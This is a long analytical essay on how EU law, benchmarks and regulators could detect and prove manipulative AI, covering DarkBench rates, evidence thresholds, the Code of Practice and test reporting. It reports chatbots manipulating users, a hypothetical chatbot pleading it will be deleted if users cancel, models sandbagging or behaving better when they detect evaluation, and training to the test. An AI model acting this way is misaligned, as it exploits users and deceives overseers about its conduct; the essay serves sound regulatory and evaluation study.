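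A list of banned practices also saves effort only when the cases it covers are alike. A false claim that only two items are left in stock is much the same in any shop. But an expression of affection means something different from a companion app than from a bank's assistant, so a rule against it would be hard to write.

Kaplow also pointed out that people who can't afford legal advice may comply better with a rule, because they can find out what it requires. That matters for small developers, who are unlikely to run an experiment on 580 people before each release. But repetition also multiplies the harm from a badly chosen rule, because the same mistake recurs in every case.

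### The blacklist in consumer law

Under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, an authority usually has to show that a practice is likely to distort the average consumer's behaviour. Annex I of the directive lists practices that are unfair "in all circumstances", so the authority doesn't have to show that they affect consumers. The list had 31 entries in 2005, including falsely claiming that a product can cure an illness, telling children directly to buy something, and telling a consumer that the trader's job or livelihood will be in jeopardy unless the consumer buys.

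In *Purely Creative* (2012), the Court of Justice showed how strict the list can be. British companies had sent letters and scratch cards telling people they had won prizes, but many of the ways to claim a prize cost money. The directive bans this practice, and the Court held that the ban applies even if the cost is only the price of a postage stamp. A company could not defend itself by showing that the prize was worth far more than the stamp.

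The Court has also stopped governments from adding their own entries. Belgium had banned most offers that combined two products, including three weeks of free breakdown cover for drivers who bought fuel. In *VTB-VAB* (2009), the Court ruled that national law could not impose a general ban on such offers, because they were not on the directive's list. Authorities have to assess unlisted practices case by case.

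### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed replacing the directive, which depends on 27 sets of national laws, with a regulation that would apply directly. The explanatory memorandum to the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) gives two reasons: national interpretations have diverged, and the Commission can take over enforcement in some cases only if the rules apply directly. The proposal keeps the substance of the directive, including its blacklist.

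Article 10 of the proposal combines a standard with a list. The standard would ban online interfaces that are "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that a new part of the blacklist would name deceptive designs that are always unfair. The EU's Digital Services Act already contains a similar standard, but only for online platforms, while Article 10 would cover every trader with an online interface.

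The EU's proposal would ban false claims that a product is almost sold out (The Brussels Times, *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs*, 2026). A draft leaked two days before publication listed ten designs, including fake notifications and free trials that quietly become paid subscriptions (Euronews, *EU to blacklist ten online design 'traps', leaked draft shows*, 2026). The proposal would also ban selling minors loot boxes, which are game purchases with random contents (Stanciuc, *Digital Fairness Act*, 2026).

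An evaluator could test a sales chatbot for false scarcity by connecting it to a stock list that shows 500 units of a product and counting how often it claims that only a few are left. The test needs no human participants, but it does need the stock list, because the same claim would be lawful if it were true. In the dark-pattern experiments by Luguri and Strahilevitz, messages urging people to act quickly did not increase sales. An authority that had to prove an effect might therefore lose a case about false urgency that it would win under a list of banned practices.

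Article 10's standard does not mention chatbots, but a chat window through which a company deals with its customers is plausibly an online interface. The proposal also addresses AI agents that act on people's behalf, according to Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) leave open whether the proposal would protect consumers well enough from problems with such agents. They also note that the proposal would write into law the Commission's existing view that continuing to use a service is a transactional decision.

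None of this is law yet. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents member states, still have to take positions, and the rules would apply 12 months after entering into force. The Commission could then fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover in cases it handled itself.

### A ban with no harm threshold

The AI Act's ban on intimate images made without consent, which has applied since 2 December 2026, has no threshold like "significant harm" or "material distortion". Someone whom an app has undressed in a picture does not have to show that they were distressed or that anybody else saw the result. This makes sense because the harm is serious and predictable, and an experiment to measure it would be indefensible.

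Applying the wording still requires judgement. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes the new point (ba) of Article 5(1), which covers "realistic" material that shows an "identifiable" person's intimate parts or shows the person in sexually explicit activities. The table's last row comes from a separate condition on providers' safeguards, and the examples are invented.

| Term | Clear case | Case that needs judgement |
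|---|---|---|
| Realistic | A fake that looks like a photograph | A detailed picture in the style of an oil painting |
| Identifiable | The person's face is visible | Only a distinctive tattoo is visible |
| Intimate parts | A fully naked body | A body in nearly transparent clothing |
| Explicit consent | Nobody asked the person | An actor signed a broad contract allowing digital copies |
| Reasonable and adequate safety measures | The provider has none | A filter stops 99% of attempts |

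According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the ban applies even to a provider that never intended its system to make such images, if the provider lacks adequate safety measures and the images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible" outcome. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples of suitable measures.

"Reproducible" brings back the problem of choosing a threshold. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one banned image in *n* attempts is:

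1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a one in 1,000 chance of producing a banned image, a user who tries ten times has a 1% chance of getting one, but someone who runs a script 1,000 times has a 63% chance. An evaluator can measure the chance per attempt using photographs of adults who have consented to the test. The Act does not specify how many attempts a provider has to withstand.

Open-source models make this harder, because users can remove safeguards from their own copies. AlgorithmWatch (2026), a group that campaigns on automated decision-making, warned in April that the ban could go too far here, arguing that providers who take appropriate precautions should not be liable when others misuse their systems or bypass the safeguards. The exception for adequate safety measures partly addresses this concern, but an authority still has to decide what is adequate for a model that anyone can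 modify.

### DarkBench, a test built on a list

Evaluators have also built tests around lists of practices. The best-known example for manipulation is *DarkBench* (2025), in which Kran, Nguyen and colleagues tested models for six dark patterns. They wrote prompts designed to provoke each pattern, then used language models to generate more, for a total of 660. They gave each prompt once to each of 14 models and had three LLM judges label the responses. Three people also labelled 1,680 responses to check the judges.

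The table shows the average rate for each pattern. The last column gives the range of Cohen's kappa between the human labels and each judge's labels.

| Pattern | What the model does | Rate | Agreement with humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sneaking | Changes the meaning of a text it was asked to rephrase or summarise | 79% | 0.42–0.56 |
| User retention | Tries to create a sense of friendship | 77% | 0.62–0.72 |
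| Harmful generation | Produces harmful content | 55% | 0.90–0.98 |
| Anthropomorphisation | Presents itself as a person | 35% | 0.64–0.75 |
| Brand bias | Favours its developer's products | 29% | 0.44–0.49 |
| Sycophancy | Reinforces the user's beliefs with even slight dishonesty | 13% | 0.27–0.73 |

The average rate across the six patterns was 48%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest rate at 30%, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B had the highest at 61%. These figures don't measure how often people encounter dark patterns in ordinary use, because Kran and colleagues wrote the prompts to provoke them.

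Listing a practice does not necessarily make it easy to recognise. The judges agreed closely with people about harmful content, but much less about sneaking, the most common pattern. One prompt asks the model to correct the grammar of a sentence calling traditional news outlets "obsolete and irrelevant". If the model replaces "irrelevant" with "less relevant", readers may disagree about whether it has changed the opinion or made a normal edit.

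Some of the patterns can also be harmless. In one user-retention prompt, a lonely person describes a terrible day and asks the chatbot for encouragement because they "could really use a friend". A model that answers warmly may count as showing a dark pattern, even though it did what the user asked. Kran and colleagues acknowledge that human-like chatbots can comfort people and reduce loneliness, but consider them a dark pattern when companies use them irresponsibly. Deciding what is irresponsible depends on context, so it requires the judgement that a list is supposed to remove.

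*DarkBench+*, a newer version by Liu, Jing and colleagues, has ten categories, 24 subcategories and 2,088 prompts in Chinese and English. Its additions include exploiting a user's lack of knowledge and using misleading logic in a model's visible reasoning. Across nearly 40 models, the average rate was 28.2% in Chinese and 28.9% in English. In English, it ranged from 11.7% for Claude Opus 4 to 43.6% for Gemma 3 27B.

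The fall from 48% to about 29% is not good evidence that models became less manipulative, since the prompts, categories and judges also changed. Liu and colleagues left out safety refusals, which can make a cautious model look worse. If a model refuses 60 of 100 harmful requests and gives a harmful answer to 10 of the others, its rate of harmful answers is 25% without the refusals and 10% with them.

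*DarkPatterns-LLM*, a benchmark by Asif and Rosales Laguan (2025), sorts manipulative outputs into seven kinds of harm, such as economic and psychological harm, rather than by kind of conduct. Evaluators who write their own lists can each test for something different, but everyone has to use a list that a legislature publishes.

Counting listed patterns does have an advantage over relying on users to report them. In *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026), 150 people planned a trip and prepared a work presentation with a chatbot scripted to use five of DarkBench's patterns. Participants could flag suspicious messages, but 80% flagged none that contained a pattern. Those who received no warnings followed 71.7% of the recommendations the chatbot steered them towards. Every group encountered the patterns, so the experiment cannot show how many of these decisions the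 patterns caused. As in the DeepMind experiments, the presence of a manipulative cue is weak evidence of its effect.

### Gaps, near-copies and harmless cases

Lists can be incomplete and go out of date. EU legislators first added to the consumer blacklist in 2019, 14 years after adopting it. Kran and colleagues based DarkBench mainly on the incentives of companies that sell chatbot subscriptions. They acknowledge that it leaves out tactics such as confirmshaming, which makes people feel bad about declining. A companion app could therefore score well on DarkBench while using guilt to keep people from leaving.

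The Digital Fairness Act would let the Commission itself add deceptive designs to the blacklist through delegated acts. Sibony and colleagues want this power to cover the whole blacklist, including practices in physical shops. However, EU treaties reserve the "essential elements" of a law for the legislators, and according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, there will be arguments about whether a new outright ban is one of them. The AI Act gives the Commission no power to extend Article 5, its list of banned practices, so the legislators had to amend the Act to ban the intimate images.

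Companies can also get around a list by slightly changing a banned practice. The directive bans telling consumers that a trader's livelihood depends on their purchase. A companion chatbot has no livelihood, but it could tell a user that it will be deleted if they cancel their subscription. The ban probably does not cover this message, although the message puts the same kind of pressure on the user. The Digital Fairness Act contains a rule against conduct that undermines compliance with its new digital chapter, but deciding what "undermines" compliance also takes judgement.

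A published test has a similar weakness. Kran and colleagues suggest using DarkBench to train models not to use dark patterns, which could help users. But a provider that trained on the 660 prompts might teach its model to handle only those prompts well. Unlike legislators, who have to publish the list of banned practices, evaluators can keep some prompts secret and replace them regularly.

A general clause, a broad standard that applies alongside the list, can cover practices that an outdated list misses and near-copies of those it bans. If the chatbot's threat of deletion is not on the blacklist, an authority can still try to show that it is likely to distort the average consumer's behaviour. The DSA Observatory (2026), a research project in Amsterdam, proposed that the directive's general clause explicitly cover the exploitation of "digital asymmetry", the advantage that companies have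 over consumers online. Authorities could then use the list to settle common cases without experiments, and run experiments for the rest.

But a general clause can only add prohibitions, so it does not help someone whose harmless conduct is on the list. A struggling bookshop that honestly tells a regular customer it will close without their support may break the rule about livelihoods. Legislators can reduce this problem by listing only conduct that rarely has an innocent use, such as lying about stock, or by writing exceptions. Kaplow noted that a rule doesn't have to be simple. A rule against chatbots expressing sadness when a user leaves could exempt fiction and role-play that the user requested, although an evaluator would then have to check what the user asked for.

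Article 5(1)(a) works somewhat like a general clause for manipulative AI, but it has no blacklist of manipulative practices, and the examples in the Commission's guidelines are not binding. False claims about stock or price and invented professional qualifications would be good candidates for a blacklist, because an evaluator can check them against records. The pleading farewell is a weaker candidate, because a ban broad enough to cover every version would also catch a chatbot that tells a user it enjoyed the conversation. An experiment on the farewell's effects is therefore probably worth running.

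## What can a test result prove to a regulator or a court?

An experiment might show that a companion chatbot keeps users online against their wishes by pleading with them when they say goodbye. The company could use that result to decide whether to remove or rewrite the message, and a regulator could use it to decide whether to investigate or fine the company. A fine requires much stronger evidence than changing a message does, so a test that is accurate enough to justify the change can be dangerously inaccurate as grounds for a fine.

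### Four uses of a score

The table distinguishes four uses of a test score by the consequences of false alarms, which flag lawful systems, and misses, which pass unlawful ones.

| Use of the score | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a miss |
|---|---|---|
| Internal check by the developer | Engineers spend time on a harmless feature | An unlawful product goes on sale |
| Trigger for an investigation | Investigators and the company lose time | The authority has to learn of the problem some other way |
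| Evidence of a breach | A lawful company may pay a fine | An unlawful company may escape if there is no other evidence |
| Safe harbour, where a pass protects the company from penalties | A lawful company has to prove its case another way | The authority cannot penalise an unlawful product |

A developer can afford a test that flags almost anything suspicious. An authority that wants to fine someone needs one that rarely flags the innocent, which is harder than it sounds when most systems are lawful. Suppose 2% of chatbots are unlawful, and a test flags 90% of the unlawful ones and 5% of the lawful ones. For 1,000 chatbots, the results would be:

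| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlawful | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Lawful | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 67 flagged chatbots, or about 27%, are unlawful. The general formula is:

share of flagged systems that are unlawful = b × s / [b × s + (1 − b) × f]

Here *b* is the share of all systems that are unlawful, *s* is the share of unlawful systems that the test flags, and *f* is the share of lawful systems that it flags.

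This test is very good as a trigger for investigations. An authority could investigate the 67 chatbots it flags instead of all 1,000 and still find 18 of the 20 unlawful ones. But the other 49 flagged chatbots are lawful, so the test would be wrong nearly three times out of four if it were the only evidence of a breach.

The authority can improve those odds in several ways. If it tests only chatbots that have drawn serious complaints, and 30% of those are unlawful, about 89% of the flagged ones will be unlawful. It can also make the test more lenient. If the test flagged only half of the unlawful chatbots but just 0.1% of the lawful ones, about 91% of those it flagged in the original market would be unlawful. If the authority instead ran a second, equally accurate test on the 67 flagged chatbots, 87% of those flagged again would be unlawful, provided the two tests make unrelated mistakes.

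Nobody can yet fill in this table with real numbers for Article 5 of the AI Act. An evaluator needs systems that courts have ruled unlawful to measure how often a test catches unlawful systems, and there do not appear to be any. The best available substitute is lawyers' opinions about which systems are unlawful, but these opinions differ.

A case about a plastic seal suggests how EU courts might treat a test that could have given a false alarm. In 2006, European Commission inspectors sealed a room at the energy company E.ON Energie during a competition investigation. The next morning the seal showed the word "VOID", which appears when someone peels the seal off, and the Commission fined the company €38 million. E.ON argued that the seal was past its shelf life and that cleaning fluid or vibrations might have triggered it. In *E.ON Energie v Commission* (2012), the Court of Justice confirmed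 that a company gets the benefit of any doubt, but held that once the Commission has evidence that is sufficient in principle, the company must prove that something interfered with that evidence and that the interference undermines it, rather than merely suggest the possibility.

If courts apply the same reasoning to the AI Act, much will depend on whether a manipulation test counts as sufficient in principle. A manufacturer can measure how often a seal fails at its single function, but a score for manipulative cues measures only part of one element of point (a). An authority would therefore need other evidence before the company had a case to rebut.

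### Manipulation in the Code of Practice

The most detailed official demands for manipulation testing come from a different part of EU law, the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The chapter applies to the most capable models, which the AI Act calls models "with systemic risk". The Code is voluntary. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed it, but Meta has not (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

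Signatories have to assess four risks for every such model: weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The Code describes harmful manipulation as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs", either across a large population or among people whose decisions have serious consequences. Unlike point (a), this covers beliefs as well as behaviour, so a model that could shift millions of political opinions is a concern even if nobody acts on them. But a chatbot that talks one pensioner out of their savings might breach point (a) and would hardly count as a systemic risk.

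Before releasing a model, signatories must evaluate it with methods that are at least state of the art. The Code's examples include question sets, simulations, adversarial testing and studies of how much a model helps people do a task. The evaluations must be reproducible, and their results must hold outside the test. Testers must try to bring out the model's full abilities and guard against "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately underperforms. The Code gives 20 business days as an appropriate minimum for evaluating most risks. Independent outside experts must also run evaluations, unless the provider cannot find any or the model is no riskier than one that has already gone through the process.

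The Code sets no threshold for manipulation, so each provider must define its own measurable levels of risk and justify which ones it considers acceptable. It must base these levels on the model's capabilities and may also include its propensities. Focusing on capability makes sense for a model that criminals might misuse, but it fits Article 5 awkwardly. A model that is very good at manipulating people when instructed to may never do so in a tutoring app, while a less capable model could do serious harm in a companion app whose instructions tell it to plead with users.

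The Code also offers less protection than a safe harbour. Providers "can rely on this chapter to comply" with their duties for models with systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Yet the Code states that following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. Those duties are also separate from Article 5, so a provider that followed every measure in the Code could still be selling a banned system.

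### Who enforces which rules?

Three bodies enforce Article 5, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Commission's AI Office covers systems whose provider also made the underlying model, and systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities cover most other systems, and the European Data Protection Supervisor covers those used by EU institutions. Only the AI Office oversees the providers of general-purpose models.

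| | Article 5 | Duties for models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Applies to | AI systems and how people use them | The models inside those systems |
| Enforced by | The AI Office, national authorities or the Data Protection Supervisor | The AI Office |
| Typical breach | Selling or using a system that meets every element of a ban | Failing to assess or reduce a serious risk |
| Role of a manipulation test | Evidence about one or more elements | Part of the duty itself |
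| Maximum fine | €35 million or 7% of turnover | €15 million or 3% of turnover |

The fourth row matters most to evaluators. A provider of a model with systemic risk can break the law by not testing for manipulation, even if the model never manipulates anyone. Point (a) contains no duty to test, and a provider with excellent tests can still be liable under it.

The Act's penalties for banned practices took effect in August 2025, but the Commission dates enforcement of the bans, set out in Article 5, from 2 August 2026. Only eight member states had notified the Commission of their contact points by March 2026, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a Chinese news report that cites the European Parliament's research service. In May, the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) noted that countries were still designating their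 authorities and that there was little practical experience of the bans. A company may therefore face a well-prepared authority in one country and none in another.

The AI Office can now demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and order the provider to reduce a risk, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties. The AI Office does not appear to have published the results of any compulsory evaluation.

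The AI Office has little capacity of its own for such work. In July 2026 it had 145 staff, including 38 in AI safety and 34 in regulation and compliance, Soares reported. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, subject to the 2027 budget. Most of the safety unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Those backgrounds are useful for testing whether a model can break into a computer network, but an experiment on thousands of people also needs behavioural scientists.

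The European Commission has been hiring contractors to fill such gaps. The EU AI Act Newsletter's *AI Office Tender* describes a €9.08 million tender in six lots, one of them on harmful manipulation. The Commission's tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, lists tasks including modelling risks, setting thresholds, building tests that are "private to the Commission", and writing a standard report template. The thresholds could become important because, under the Code, each provider otherwise picks its own.

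The research organisation FAR.AI won the lot on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, as it announced in *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*. A consultancy won the lot on sociotechnical risks and will work on it until the end of 2028, according to Technopolis Group's *AI safety project work the European Commission’s AI Office* (2026). No organisation appears to have publicly announced that it won the manipulation lot. The contracts cover models, so a national authority with a case against a small companion app may have to design its own test.

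### Harmonised standards

EU law comes closest to a safe harbour in its rules for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. At the Commission's request, the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write harmonised standards, which are technical documents on how to meet a law's requirements. Once the Commission publishes a reference to a standard in the EU's Official Journal, the law presumes that a system following it meets the requirements the standard covers. An authority can rebut this "presumption of conformity" with evidence, and a company can prove compliance without following the standard.

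The AI Act applies the same presumption to general-purpose models, but not to the prohibitions in Article 5. A hiring tool could meet every standard on accuracy and data quality and still exploit applicants' vulnerabilities.

The standards are late. The Commission originally wanted them by April 2025, but it appears not to have published a reference to any standard under the Act in the Official Journal yet. In November 2025 it proposed to start most of the high-risk rules six months after it confirmed that standards and other support were ready. The legislators chose fixed dates instead, 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. If the standards aren't ready by then, companies will have to comply without them.

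Critics also object to who writes the standards. The legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius argued in 2021 that much of the real rule-making under the Act would happen in CEN and CENELEC, which have little experience with fundamental rights and where civil society groups have limited influence. Knowing how to measure a gap in error rates between men and women does not qualify an engineer to decide how large a gap the law should allow.

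Supporters can reply that a regulator with a few dozen technical staff could not write these documents alone, and that the courts still make the final decision. In *James Elliott* (2016), a dispute over defective building materials, the Court of Justice held that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that it can interpret them. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), it found an overriding public interest in access to such standards, which companies normally have to buy.

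It would be sensible for technical bodies to specify how to measure and report a gap between groups, and for legislators and courts to decide how large a gap is acceptable. But the two tasks can't be fully separated, because the choice of measure already favours some people over others, as Amsterdam found when it tested its welfare model for bias. And if the standard contains no limit, the provider sets its own until a court rules, although a company that profits from the system is a worse judge of people's rights than a standards committee.

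### When developers and models adapt to the test

Any fixed test loses accuracy once people know a good score has legal value, because it is usually cheaper to train a model on the test's questions than to redesign a product. Developers may not intend to cheat. An engineer may believe that removing guilt-tripping phrases has improved a chatbot when it now guilt-trips users in other words.

In the earlier example, suppose the makers of unlawful chatbots tune their products so that the test catches only 30% of them instead of 90%. The number of unlawful chatbots that pass rises from 2 to 14. The test still flags 49 lawful ones, so only 6 of the 55 flagged chatbots (11%) are unlawful, and the rest come from honest companies that have not studied the test.

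A model can also behave differently during a test even if its developer did not train it to. Researchers have found that some advanced models can often distinguish an evaluation from ordinary use, and that some behave better when they detect one. The Code lists a model's ability to detect that it is being evaluated as a possible source of systemic risk. Regulators have faced a similar problem with cars. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only while they lasted. Researchers had found the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads, where one car emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides.

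An evaluator who keeps some prompts secret can also detect this kind of training by comparing a model's results on published and secret prompts of the same difficulty. If a chatbot uses manipulative cues in 3% of its answers to the published prompts but 22% of its answers to the secret ones, its developer has probably trained it on the published set. The Code partly protects secret prompts, because signatories promise not to train on outside evaluators' prompts without permission.

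Keeping test prompts secret becomes a problem in court, where a company must be able to challenge the evidence against it. An authority could show the prompts to the company's experts under a duty of confidentiality and then retire them. Each contested case would use up part of the test, so the authority would need a steady supply of new prompts.

Data from real use, like the exhaust measurements, can reveal behaviour that does not appear in laboratory tests. The Code expects signatories to monitor their models after release, for example through user feedback or logs that protect privacy. In July 2026 the AI Office and signatories discussed how such data could complement evaluations before release, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*. If a chatbot pleads in 2% of test conversations and 20% of real ones, either the model detected the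 test or the test did not resemble ordinary use. Either would be a good reason to distrust the 2%. Because the company usually holds the logs, an authority should choose the sample itself.

Evaluators also need to revise their tests as products, tactics and the law change. Revision makes it harder to follow trends, as with DarkBench and its successor, but an evaluator can keep, say, a fifth of the secret prompts from one version to the next and use them to compare results.

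### What a test report should contain

A judge or regulator who did not see a test can rely only on what the evaluator wrote down. In the United States, federal judges decide whether expert evidence is reliable enough for a jury to hear. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), the Supreme Court suggested that they consider whether others can test the method, whether other experts have reviewed it, and what its known or potential error rate is. EU courts have no such list and weigh evidence more freely, but a company's lawyers would probably ask similar questions.

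The Code requires providers to give the AI Office a report on each model with systemic risk, including how they ran and scored each evaluation. A report for an Article 5 case must also connect the score to the elements of a ban.

| Part of the report | What to record |
|---|---|
| Legal question | The element tested, the definition used and its source, and the elements left untested |
| System | The exact version, its instructions, settings and safeguards, and whether the evaluator tested the product or only the model |
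| People and prompts | How the evaluator chose them, which languages and vulnerable groups they cover, and which prompts were secret |
| Comparison | What the control group saw and why that is a fair alternative |
| Scoring | The labelling instructions, who or what applied them, and how well the labels agreed on clear and borderline cases |
| Results | Raw counts, margins of error, separate figures for each group, and results at more than one threshold |
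| Errors | How often the test missed planted violations and flagged harmless cases |
| History | The plan written before the test, and every run, including abandoned ones |
| Interests | Who paid, who had access, and who could block publication |

A report can easily leave out other runs of the same test, and those runs can change what the reported result means. If an unlawful chatbot has a 10% chance of passing a test, and its developer runs the test five times with independent errors, the chance of at least one pass is 41%. If the developer then reported only a passing run, the report could be completely accurate and still mislead a court.

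The records should include many of the conversations themselves. The Code requires at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation, though the AI Office can ask for more. If 10% of a model's replies are manipulative, there is a 59% chance that five random replies will include none. Even an evaluator who finds no manipulation in 300 random conversations can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 1%. For a chatbot that holds a million conversations a day, a rate just under 1% would mean nearly 10,000 manipulative ones daily.

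The conclusion should cover only the legal element tested. An evaluator might report that the farewell raised the share of adult users who stayed for another ten minutes from 20% to 30%, that most of them had said they wanted to leave, and that the test did not measure harm. A court can combine that finding with medical records or the company's emails. A statement that the chatbot "complies with Article 5" is much less useful, because the court would have to work out which parts of the law the evaluator had considered.

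The provider should also keep a working copy of the model version tested. Companies change their models often, and a case may reach court years after the conversations took place. Without the old version, the other side's expert can reread the transcripts but cannot repeat the test.
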